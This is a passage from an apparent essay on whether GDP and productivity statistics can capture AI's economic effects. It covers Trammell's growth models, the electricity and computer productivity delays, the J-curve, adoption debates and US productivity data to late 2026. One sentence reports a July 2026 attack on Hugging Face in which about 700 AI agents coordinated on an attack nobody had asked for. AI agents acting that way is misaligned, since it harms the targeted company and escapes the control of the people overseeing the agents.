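If people spend 20% of their money on a good and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2% to real growth.

In Trammell's main example, the economy at first produces only food. The quantity of food grows 5% a year, so real GDP does too. Then somebody invents string quartets. The supply of food keeps growing at 5%, but the supply of quartets grows at only 1%. People get less and less out of extra food, so they spend a rising share of their money on quartets.

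| Share of spending on quartets | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 1.4% |

Eventually almost all spending goes on quartets, and growth approaches 1%. Yet people always have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and they have music as well. If quartets take half of all spending for ten years, GDP rises by 34% over that time, compared with 63% in an economy that never invented them.

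If the quartets disappear again, both economies have the same food and no music, but the one that used to have quartets has a lower real GDP. Losing them lowered its GDP further. Real GDP therefore depends on how an economy reached its current output as well as on the output itself.

Real GDP would not have this problem if everyone had the same tastes and spent the same proportion of their budget on each good however rich they were. It would then depend only on what people consume, and a higher figure would always be better. But these proportions change as people get richer. A billionaire spends a smaller proportion of their budget on basic calories than someone who is starving.

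Trammell acknowledges that newer goods don't always grow more slowly, since semiconductors came later than musical performances and have grown much faster. But he gives two reasons why many new goods arriving at once could reduce growth. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more goods, so each one improves more slowly. New goods are also expensive at first, so firms make few of them, which slows improvement where firms learn mainly by producing.

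He also has a more extreme model, in which every good eventually becomes free, yet growth never speeds up. For example, anyone can now open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so the supply of that book has in effect grown enormously. But readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce, so this growth doesn't show up in GDP.

In the model, goods become free one after another. Let i be the time left before a particular good becomes free, measured so that people buy only goods with i between 0 and 1. With the tastes that Trammell assumes, the numbers are:

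share of spending = −4i log(i)

growth in quantity = −1/(i log(i))

As i approaches zero, the quantity grows without limit and the share of spending shrinks to zero. The product of the two expressions is always 4, so real GDP grows at a constant 400% a year even as one good after another becomes unlimited. The constant growth is the important result, since the 400% figure itself depends on the units Trammell chose.

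### Gaps that better statistics could fill

Most critics of real GDP have other well-known defects in mind, such as that it largely ignores the benefit of free products. In a project called GDP-B, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to correct this by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a product for a while. If 100 million people would each want $300 to go without a free chatbot for a year, the chatbot is worth $30 billion a year to them, even if little of that appears in GDP.

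Statisticians also leave out of GDP the work that people do for themselves. Cooking a meal adds to GDP when a restaurant does it, but not when people cook for themselves at home. AI could widen this gap. If someone does their tax return with a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $300, GDP no longer includes that sale, even though the return still gets done. Health, leisure and the weather are harder to price, but in principle surveys could cover them too. Conversable Economist suggests that several extra decades of healthy life might matter more to people than anything AI does for economic growth.

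These gaps are real and might be large for AI, but Trammell classes them as measurement problems. A perfect survey would fix the gap left by free products, but not the problem in the quartet example. There, statisticians record every loaf and concert at the correct price, and growth still falls because people have something better to spend their money on.

### The defence of GDP

The obvious reply is that GDP seems to track how well off people are. People in countries with high GDP per person are usually better off than people in countries with low GDP per person. Within a country, years, decades and centuries of high GDP tend to be better than those of low GDP. Trammell accepts all of this.

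He answers that these comparisons are between places and times that actually existed, whereas the question about a new technology is how possible futures compare. He supports this with a longer version of the quartets example, in which food grows 5% a year, quartets 2.5%, haircuts 1.67%, and so on. An economy that has invented n goods then grows at 5/n per cent in the long run. Every invention makes people better off but slows growth, so if we could choose between these futures, we should pick the one with the lowest growth.

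GDP and welfare still correlate in all the familiar ways in this odd world. Countries that can afford more food and more music have higher GDP. A bad harvest lowers both GDP and welfare for a year. Over a century, people get more of the old goods and some new ones, and GDP rises too. So we can't infer from these correlations that the future with faster growth is better.

Trammell's example proves only that GDP could mislead. He designed it so that later goods always grow more slowly, and he doesn't claim to know how likely that is. He believes that growth and prosperity are weakly linked across the plausible futures of the next 20 years or more, but says it seems next to impossible to agree on how probable each future is. He also says GDP remains a reasonable guide for someone who only wants to know whether life in the US is better in 2030 than in 2026.

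Measured growth can be a poor guide to how much AI has contributed. Estimating that contribution means comparing the country as it is with the same country without AI, which is the kind of comparison Trammell warns about. Suppose AI leads to many new services, and people spend a lot on them while they are still scarce. Growth might then be no higher with AI than without it, and an economist who subtracted one figure from the other would conclude that AI had contributed nothing.

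### What full automation would change

In most growth models, AI could still raise GDP a great deal if machines could do *everything*. Jones and Tonetti cite several papers on this possibility, including a 2020 literature review by Trammell and Anton Korinek, in which growth explodes once AI automates both the production of goods and the search for new ideas.

Suppose that K robots can produce anything, including more robots, and that each could build A robots a year if it did nothing else. Total output is AK. If the economy invests a share s of its output in new robots, it gains sAK robots a year, so both the number of robots and output grow at the rate sA.

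For example, suppose an economy has 100 robots that can each build two robots a year, and it invests 20% of its output. It adds 40 robots in the first year, so output grows by 40%. At that rate the economy doubles in about two years. If a tenth of the robots wear out each year, growth is still 30%. If better technology lets each robot build four robots a year, growth rises to 80% before wear. Today's economy can't grow this way because machines need people to work with them, and factories can't produce more workers. This limit disappears once robots do all the work.

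The rate at which robots could copy themselves, A, might be enormous. Trammell points out that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he sees no reason why machines should be slower in the long run. He also argues that if robots could do everything people do at 100 times the speed, they could make the next thousand years' worth of inventions in ten years.

New ideas can also make growth accelerate before automation is complete. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this feedback with a number, Φ, which roughly compares the growth that current automation and improvements in workers' own productivity would generate with the growth the economy already has. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. In the March version, Φ is 0.95 when AI continues the past trend in automation and 2.06 when all machines improve like computers. In the January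 draft, which used a higher elasticity, Φ was 1.4 in the first case. Lowering this one uncertain input therefore turned an eventual explosion into steady growth, but changed income in 2060 by only a few per cent.

Trammell calls the robot argument powerful but doesn't fully trust it. If people keep shifting their spending to whatever remains scarce, robots could produce vast quantities of everything that exists today while measured growth stays modest. Some discoveries may also have to happen one after another, no matter how many robots work on them.

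His estimates are therefore very wide. He thinks full automation will probably happen, and that growth about a million times faster than today's is then a natural central case. But he also sees about a 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen tenfold. Even with full automation, he sees a 1 in 4 chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate. Together, these give about even odds that growth peaks below ten times today's rate.

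Some of the limits on Trammell's list have little to do with the robots' abilities. He notes that a ban on renting out beaches and historical artefacts would make people worse off but help real GDP to explode, because people would spend the money instead on things that robots can make in any quantity.

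## Why the gain comes late: electricity, computers and the cost of reorganising work

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Offices had been buying computers for years, yet US productivity growth had slowed sharply in the 1970s and had not recovered. Economists call this the Solow paradox. Growth eventually picked up. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, says US output per hour grew roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before growth faded again.

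Anyone who judged computers by the statistics of 1987 would therefore have underestimated them. Judging AI by today's statistics may be the same mistake, but that depends on why the gain from computers came late.

### Factories built around a shaft

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, thought the same thing had happened with electricity. David (1989) suggested that someone in 1900 might have said that electric dynamos could be seen "everywhere but in the economic statistics". He developed the comparison in a short article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

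The light bulb dates from 1879, and the first power stations followed soon after. But by the turn of the century, only 3% of US homes used electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Motors reached about half of factory power only around 1920. Productivity growth in US manufacturing accelerated after the First World War (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*), so the gain took about forty years to arrive.

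In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Managers had to put certain machines close to the engine, even if that meant carrying half-finished goods back and forth across the building. When owners first switched to electricity, they often replaced the steam engine with a dynamo but kept the shaft and the layout, so productivity barely improved, according to History News Network.

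The larger gain came from giving every machine its own small motor. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains that this let architects remove the heavy shafts and design lighter, single-storey buildings, where managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Workers could also start and stop their own machines, so they needed more training and different contracts. David and Wright found that the new kind of factory saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

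Owners who understood what electric motors could do still had good reason to wait if their steam factories were sound. Suppose a new electric factory costs $100,000 and saves $5,000 a year. An owner with a sound steam factory would need 20 years to recover the money. A competitor who has to build a factory anyway might pay only $10,000 extra for the electric design, and would recover that in two years.

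### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that reorganisation also distorts the statistics. To benefit from a new technology, a firm has to train its staff, redesign its work and write software. This takes paid hours that could have gone into making things to sell, but it also creates assets that will be useful for years, such as a trained workforce and a better way of working. Economists call these assets intangible, and accountants mostly don't count them. While the firm is building them, statisticians count the hours but not the assets, so they underestimate productivity. Later, when the assets help the firm sell more, statisticians count the extra sales but not the assets behind them, so they overestimate productivity.

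For example, a furniture maker has ten workers who each produce $100,000 worth of furniture a year, and for simplicity it has no other inputs. In the first year two of them spend all their time building an online ordering system, which is valued at the $200,000 of furniture they would otherwise have made. In the second year all ten make furniture, and the system brings in an extra $220,000 before it becomes obsolete.

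| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sold | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $1,220,000 |
| Measured productivity per worker | $100,000 | $80,000 | $122,000 |
| Value of the ordering system built | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Sales due to the ordering system | $0 | $0 | $220,000 |
| Productivity with the system counted | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 20% and then rises by more than half. If the system counts as output in the first year and as an input in the second, productivity doesn't change. The firm has made an investment with a 10% return. If the technology had also made the workers better at their jobs, productivity in the last row would rise too, but measured productivity would still fall first.

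For a whole economy, the error depends on how fast investment is growing:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = h × v × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Here h is the hidden investment that accompanies each dollar of counted investment, and v is counted investment as a share of output. Suppose every dollar spent on computers comes with $2 of uncounted training and redesign, and computer spending is 5% of output. If that spending grows 20% a year and the stock of computers grows 8%, measured growth is too low by 2 × 0.05 × 0.12, or 1.2 percentage points. If spending growth later drops to 2% while the stock still grows 8%, measured growth is too high by 0.6 points. When spending and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even though firms are still training people.

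Estimating h is hard because the hidden investment is by definition unrecorded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. If a company owns $1 million of computers and investors value them at $3 million, the other $2 million is presumably the training and software that make the computers useful. In the published version (2021), they estimate that US TFP at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official figure if it counted the intangibles that go with computer hardware and software. This gap in the level of TFP built up over decades, so the effect on growth in any one year is much smaller.

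The estimate depends on the assumption that share prices reflect hidden assets. A company's shares may also be expensive because it has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, so a bubble in AI shares would look like a large stock of useful reorganization. The ratios are also imprecise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that investors value each dollar of computers at as much as $11.80, with a standard error of about $4, or a range of roughly $4 to $20.

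They also asked whether hidden AI investment could explain why US growth was lower in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007. The missing output came to $107 billion for 2017, and companies' measured AI investment in 2016 was an estimated $26–39 billion, so each measured dollar would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment to account for the gap. They called this "not implausible" for 2017 but thought AI spending had been too small to explain much of the shortfall in earlier years. The calculation gives the ratio the explanation would require, rather than a measured ratio. A useless technology would also lower measured productivity while firms spent money on it, but productivity would never recover, which nobody can see during the dip.

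### The dip inside US factories

Recent evidence on AI comes from individual businesses, so we can see what firms do during the dip. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021, and compared the answers with performance data on tens of thousands of businesses. Their definition of AI covers machines that learn about their surroundings and make predictions, recommendations or decisions, such as a camera system that looks for defects. The surveys came before ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about chatbots.

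Businesses that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity (TFP). Firms that choose AI may differ from others, so McElheran and colleagues also estimated the effect for businesses whose adoption depended on whether the plant had people with AI skills. For these businesses, the productivity loss was about 44%. The researchers don't consider that loss typical, and the estimate isn't very stable, since MIT Sloan reported an earlier one of around 60 percentage points.

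Much of the loss was apparently real, not just an effect of uncounted assets. Half-finished goods piled up, and firms bought industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants did worst. They gave up structured management practices that had worked well before, which can explain about half of their TFP loss. The AI systems may therefore have been good at their own tasks, although poor predictions could still account for part of the other half.

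Early adopters later grew faster on average, especially the young ones. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with roughly 2% higher labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. Among plants of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over a four-year period in which the sector shrank by 1.5%. These figures cover only plants that survived, which makes the recovery look better than it was. The researchers also don't know exactly when each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they can't say when the gains overtake the losses.

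### Perhaps the early machines weren't good enough

Electricity and computers may also have been slow to raise output because the early versions were poor. If so, the small gains in output in 1900 and 1987 accurately reflected low capability, and the same might be true of AI.

Electricity is better evidence than computers that slow reorganization delayed the gain. The dynamo that replaced a steam engine turned the shaft just as well, and productivity rose only after owners rebuilt the factory. But the rebuilt factory needed small motors that were cheap and reliable enough to put on every machine, so part of the forty-year delay was probably spent waiting for those motors.

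The late gain from computers is harder to explain by reorganisation alone. Between 1987 and 1997 firms learned to use computers, but computers also became much faster and cheaper, and the World Wide Web appeared. A bookshop in 1987 couldn't have sold books on the web, however well it reorganised. AI is more like computers than electricity in this respect, because better models come out long before most firms have finished reorganising around the old ones.

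The comparison with electricity and computers is also selective, because they are famous for having eventually raised output. Plenty of other inventions had little effect on output in their first twenty years and little in the next twenty either. We would therefore expect a new technology to have a small economic effect at first whether it later succeeds or fails. David's history shows that a long delay is possible, but it doesn't show how many technologies with small early effects go on to have large ones.

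### Whether firms would hire an AI

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Nadella, thinks AI's gains are delayed because the models lack necessary skills. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025), he wrote that large companies were failing to transform their work with AI because it was hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy. He thought this was largely because the models didn't learn on the job as a person does. That December, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he went further and called the usual story about slow adoption "cope".

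Patel argues that an AI that could really work like a person would spread through companies faster than human employees do. A new employee takes months to learn how a company works. An AI could read all the company's messages and documents in minutes, and copies of it could share what each had learned. Companies hire people all the time despite the trouble, so they would have even more reason to take on such an AI. Yet AI companies' revenue was tiny compared with what firms pay their office staff. Patel concludes that the models lack human skills, such as the judgement to handle a hundred small tasks that change from day to day.

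The logic is sound, but it shows only that something is missing. An AI that could do 95% of an accountant's work, and couldn't learn the other 5%, might fail to replace the accountant and still be extremely capable. So low revenue is good evidence that AI can't yet fully replace a worker, but poor evidence of how far away that is. By the same logic, if low revenue in 2025 meant that skills were missing, the ninefold rise in what existing customers spend on Claude suggests that AI has since gained some of them, though lower prices and better products may also have contributed.

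Patel's comparison works best for an AI that can take over a person's job without anything else changing, because the firm would not have to reorganise first. Factory owners first used the dynamo in a similar way, fitting it into their existing factories. A company that put AI workers into jobs designed for people would save on wages, but it might need years to learn how best to organise work around them. AI companies' revenue could then jump long before national productivity did, so Patel's argument is stronger for revenue than for GDP.

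Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish inventing better AI methods from developing products, and both from people and organizations adopting those products. Methods may improve within months, but organizations, laws and habits change slowly, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Even if an AI doctor has processed all the patient records, a hospital can't use it until somebody establishes how it fails and who is responsible when it does.

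This is a gap in Patel's argument, since a new human doctor arrives with a licence and the hospital already knows how to work with one. But it applies much less to ordinary office work, where a company can try an AI system without asking permission. If AI could fully do that work and firms still hardly used it after several years, Narayanan and Kapoor's account would not easily explain why.

### When a better worker doesn't make a better firm

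A third explanation comes from *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), which describes an economy where large gains in AI's abilities can have rather little effect even though firms immediately use AI wherever it is profitable. Imas, Koh and Legg, all at Google DeepMind, distinguish competence (skill at particular tasks) from coordination (the ability to work well with others).

In their example, making a product takes both coding and writing. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores on the two skills, which is the weak-links formula with σ = 0.5. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of only 1.8, because the weak skill holds back the strong one. But a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. Now add an AI that scores 4 on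 both. Tested alone, it is more than twice as good as either person. Yet a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers produces 25% more per member than a firm of the same size made up of AI copies that coordinate equally well. A benchmark that tests one worker at a time would not detect this advantage. Firms would still use the AI where it was cheap enough. When Imas and colleagues add an AI about as good as the average person working alone, specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90, but all fourteen people in the example keep their jobs.

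Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. In the example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

With coordination of 0.75, the best size is 6 workers. At 0.9 it is about 17 and at 0.99 it is 174, while above 1 there is no limit. Doubling the workers' competence doubles output per worker but leaves the best size at 6. Imas and colleagues think today's AI is in this position, increasingly good at tasks but still poor at working in teams. They cite studies from 2025 in which groups of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, and in which adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%. Newer models may well do better. They also cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a breakdown of coordination. That example partly counts against their view, because about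 700 agents did work together on an attack nobody had asked for.

The change can be sudden. In one version of the example, AI's task skills stay fixed while its coordination gradually rises. At a coordination of about 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms, and the number of employed specialists falls from twelve to zero. Imas and colleagues stress that these are results of their assumptions, not forecasts. Still, the example shows how output and employment might barely reflect steady progress in AI until it passed some threshold.

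*Organizing Intelligence* is closer to Patel than to Narayanan and Kapoor, although it also explains why impressive models have changed so little. Coordination is something that AI systems can or can't do, so in this account a small economic effect does reveal a missing capability, though one that most benchmarks don't test.

### How to tell slow adoption from missing capability

Slow adoption and missing capability both predict a small effect on output at first, but they differ in other predictions.

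| What to look at | If adoption is slow | If capability is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that keep using the same AI model | Results improve each year as the firm reorganizes | Results level off until a better model arrives |
| New firms designed around AI | They soon outperform established firms | They run into the same failures |
| Trials in which experts redesign the work and the law permits the use | AI does the job | AI still needs constant correction |
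| Work where rules forbid AI | Use jumps when the rules change | Use stays low |

The young plants that McElheran and colleagues studied provide some evidence for slow adoption in manufacturing, since they had fewer established practices to change. But new firms are an imperfect test, because their founders can choose work that AI already does well. Holding the AI model fixed is also difficult, since firms rarely keep an old one for years when a better one is available.

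The dispute is also partly about what counts as a capability. Suppose a company spends six months writing instructions and connecting an AI to its records, and the AI then does the job well. Capability is usually defined as what a system can do when properly set up, so by that definition the AI was capable all along and adoption took six months. Patel would agree about what happened but say that the AI lacked an important skill, because a person could have learned the job without all that help. Researchers could avoid this confusion by reporting how much set-up a system needed as well as how well it worked afterwards.

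Time spent checking AI's work can also reflect either missing capability or slow adoption. Frey argues that computers were easier to benefit from than AI because a spreadsheet does arithmetic reliably, whereas AI can produce a plausible answer that is wrong. His example is Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, which filed a court motion in 2026 with made-up citations that the opposing lawyers caught. If a lawyer saves four hours by letting AI draft a motion and spends three hours checking it, the firm gains only one hour. The three hours reflect missing capability if the lawyer keeps finding invented cases, but slow adoption if the lawyer has found nothing wrong in the last 500 motions and the firm's insurer still insists on the check. Firms could tell which by recording how many errors their checks find.

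## What national productivity figures show up to late 2026

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but its growth rate is ordinary compared with the last eighty years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.9% over the three months. It rose 2.1% over the year to that quarter. The figures cover businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP.

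| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year since 2019 have raised output per hour to almost 5% above the old trend. But AI doesn't explain the timing well, because growth over four quarters has slowed from 3.5% in the spring of 2024 to 2.1%, while AI models have improved greatly. Using this series alone to measure AI capability would lead to the false conclusion that AI had been getting worse for two years.

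### How much the figures change afterwards

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has to estimate both output and hours, and both estimates change as better data arrive. In early March 2026, it reported productivity growth of 2.8% for the last quarter of 2025. Less than three weeks later, it cut the figure to 1.8% (Reuters, *US fourth-quarter productivity growth revised sharply lower*). The whole cut came from output growth, which was revised from 2.6% to 1.5% (Haver Analytics, *Productivity Growth*, 2026). The productivity figure was down to 1.6% by June and 1.2% in November, less than half the first estimate.

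| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimates | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8%, 1.6% | 1.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | | 2.1% |

Revisions can reverse the direction of a reported change. In May, Fortune (2026) discussed why productivity growth had slowed in the first quarter of 2026 while the economy was still expanding. According to the November figures, productivity growth actually rose slightly that quarter, from 1.2% to 1.4%.

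Growth figures for a whole year can also be revised substantially. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity had risen 1.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and it now estimates 2.7%. Most of the difference comes from hours worked, whose estimated growth was revised from 0.9% to 0.4%. Averages over longer periods change much less. During 2026 the Bureau's estimate of average annual growth since late 2019 stayed between 2.0% and 2.2%.

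The latest figure, productivity growth of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, will probably change too. It uses output data from October, before the government raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter by 0.9 points. If the estimate of hours worked stays the same, the Bureau could revise productivity growth up by about a point in its next release, due on 8 December.

The US government estimates GDP in two ways, from what people spend and from what they earn. The two totals should be equal, since every dollar spent is income for somebody else, but the estimates can differ. For the third quarter of 2025, the spending estimate first showed growth of 4.3% and the income estimate showed 2.4%, according to NDTV Profit's *US GDP Grows 4.3% In Third Quarter, Fastest In Two Years*. That gap of 1.9 percentage points is larger than most forecasts of what AI will add to growth in a year.

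### How a data centre enters GDP

The spending version of GDP is a simple sum:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Suppose a company builds a $1 billion data centre in Ohio. It pays US builders $300 million and buys $700 million of servers from Taiwan. Investment rises by $1 billion and imports rise by $700 million, so GDP rises by $300 million.

Trade can swing a lot between quarters. In the third quarter of 2025, net exports accounted for about 1.6 points of the 4.3% GDP growth, after moving up and down earlier in the year. Many economists therefore prefer a narrower measure, sales of goods and services to domestic consumers and businesses, which grew 3%. During an AI boom, though, that measure is also flawed because it includes servers imported from Taiwan.

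The data centre's effect on GDP after it opens matters more for judging AI. Suppose it sells $400 million of computing a year to US firms and spends $100 million on electricity. The data centre adds $300 million of value and the power company adds $100 million. But if the customers sell no more than before, the $400 million they spend on computing reduces the value they add by the same amount, and GDP doesn't change. If the computing lets them sell an extra $500 million, GDP rises by $500 million.

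When businesses buy AI services, GDP rises only if they use them to produce more. Sales to consumers and exports count toward GDP directly. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board report that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. Gross output is an industry's total sales before subtracting what it buys from other industries, so it can grow fast while GDP barely moves.

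US statisticians count a company's spending on research, or on writing its own software, as investment, and they value the results at roughly what they cost to produce. An AI company that pays its researchers $1 billion to develop a useless model therefore adds about as much to GDP as one that pays the same for an excellent model.

GDP is also a gross figure, which means statisticians don't subtract depreciation. If the Ohio servers last five years, $140 million of the $300 million that the data centre adds each year only makes up for their loss of value. This omission matters more for chips than for railways, since a railway is still useful after thirty years.

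### What caused the pickup

Carollo and colleagues trace the pickup to causes older than generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) and conclude that AI's effects on total US productivity appear small so far. They think productivity growth may rise further over the next several years, as companies build more data centres and as workers and firms learn to use AI more effectively. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the autumn revisions raised growth in 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 points each. Those revisions are too small to change the overall findings.

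#### Which industries improved

If AI caused the pickup, the industries that use it most should have improved most. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, tested this by calculating each industry's contribution to national productivity growth, which is roughly the industry's own growth multiplied by its share of the economy. For example, an industry that makes up 10% of the economy and grows 5% more productive contributes 0.5 percentage points.

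Together, the industries contributed about 2.5 points a year from mid-2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.2 points in the 2010s. Few industries were responsible. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries from the lowest contribution to the highest and found that the first 64% of the economy added nothing overall, because losses in some industries cancelled gains in others. The four largest contributors were retail, information, professional services and real estate, which had also been the largest in the 2010s, before AI chatbots were widely used.

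In industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. But the industries that took up AI early may be ones that always improve quickly, as software does. When each industry is compared with itself in the 2010s, the link almost disappears. AI use explains less than 3% of the differences in how much each industry's contribution to productivity growth changed. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers use less AI.

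This second comparison is fairer but still imperfect, because AI could greatly improve a small industry while hardly affecting the national total. The change in each industry's own growth rate would be more useful. The data also stop in mid-2025, so they can't reflect the effects of the much stronger models released since.

#### What is left after counting the machines

TFP leaves out growth that comes from extra equipment. The San Francisco Fed publishes a version that also tries to leave out growth from working people and machines harder. For example, a restaurant might serve 10% more meals with the same cooks and ovens because the town is busy, not because it has found a better way of cooking.

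The two adjustments can remove most of the growth in output per hour. Suppose output per hour grows 2.0% and equipment per hour grows 3.6%. With a capital share of one third, the added equipment accounts for 1.2 points of the output growth. If busier workplaces account for another 0.6 points, 0.2 points are left for better technology and management.

These numbers are invented, but the remainder is close to the 0.2% growth over a year that Frey found when he looked up the San Francisco Fed's figure in spring 2026. He describes it as labour productivity, though the bank's adjusted measure is of TFP. The low number supports his view that AI won't match even the short computer boom, but his main argument is about the time people spend checking AI's work and doesn't depend on this figure. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* also cites San Francisco Fed research in which productivity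 gains are close to zero once the effect of investment is removed.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, did a similar calculation. In July he told 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, that TFP growth in 2026 was negative, meaning the US was producing less with the same equipment and workers. At the time, the Bureau put first-quarter productivity growth at 0.3%. It has since raised this to 1.4%, and the revision may have erased some of the decline he found.

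I would put less weight on TFP than Frey and Mihov do, at least for judging AI. If a firm rents servers for $1 million a year and its staff produce $1 million more with them, output per hour rises because of AI, but TFP doesn't change, since the extra equipment explains the extra output. Servers training next year's model lower measured TFP, because they count as equipment before they have produced anything for a customer. The uncounted staff training and redesign behind the J-curve lower it further. Near-zero TFP growth shows that AI hasn't yet produced much more than it costs, but AI may still have affected what workers produce.

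#### Estimates of AI's share

Furman told 冯 that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points to US productivity in total since 2019. That is about a tenth of the almost 5% by which output per hour now exceeds the old trend. He thinks AI certainly helped but was not necessarily the main cause. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot* describes a San Francisco Fed analysis with a similar estimate of 0.25 to 0.5 points so far.

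The St. Louis Fed's estimate is higher. Its researchers asked workers how many hours they saved by using generative AI, and estimated from the answers that it had raised productivity by 1.1% by late 2024 relative to 2022, according to Fortune (2026). Productivity grew about 5% over 2023 and 2024 together, so AI would account for a fifth of that growth, and for half of the growth above the 2010s pace.

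That estimate seems too high to me for a period when workers used AI for only a small part of their working time. They may overestimate the time they save, and a saved hour doesn't add an hour's worth of output if they spend it in meetings or finish early. But the survey is the only national evidence specifically about AI, so its figure is a reasonable upper estimate for those years.

Furman expects productivity growth to settle at about 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%. He contrasts this with the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for, which is also the benchmark Nadella proposed.

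#### The case for seeing AI in the data

Erik Brynjolfsson, whose work on the J-curve predicted that productivity would dip before it rose, thinks the US may have reached the rising part of the curve. In the Financial Times in February 2026, he estimated that US productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade. He pointed out that the government had just revised its count of new jobs sharply downward while output seemed to be growing strongly, which implies more output per worker.

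Later data only partly support that estimate. He relied on forecasts that GDP had grown 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, but the first official figure was 1.4%. The Bureau now puts productivity growth in 2025 at 2.3%, which is still well above the 2010s rate but not close to double it.

The pattern he noticed has continued, however. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose 2.3% while hours rose only 0.2%. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, sees this as an emerging structural shift. It suggests early effects of AI as one possible cause, alongside greater efficiency and a better match between workers and jobs.

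Mint cautions that the gap isn't unusual, since output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of all years since 1950. Mint adds that the gap can appear without anyone becoming more productive. Suppose nine workers each produce $100 an hour and a tenth produces $40. The average is $94. If the tenth worker leaves, the average rises to $100, an increase of more than 6%, though the other nine produce no more than before. Mint thinks something like this happened in the US, because tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. A sharp fall in temporary jobs would have had the same effect.

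Comparing the US with Europe is a rough test of whether access to AI is enough to speed up productivity growth, since firms in Paris and Munich can buy much the same AI as firms in Chicago. Quartz reports that US productivity has recently grown faster than that of the advanced European economies. If access were enough, Europe should have had a pickup too. Either US firms use AI much more, or other factors explain most of the difference.

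Productivity has picked up, but there is little evidence that AI caused it. CNA's *Fed must dig deep on AI impact to make right rate calls* quotes Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, as saying in February 2026 that most studies of the whole economy find "limited evidence of a significant AI effect", perhaps because it is too early.

### How long a real acceleration takes to detect

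Productivity growth varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology, and that variation can obscure a small acceleration for a long time.

Let s be the standard deviation of annual growth, which is roughly how far a typical year is from the average. If years are independent, the average of n years has a standard error of s/√n. A common rule is to take a change seriously when it is at least two standard errors, so an acceleration of d points stands out when d = 2s/√n. Solving for the number of years gives:

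n = (2s/d)²

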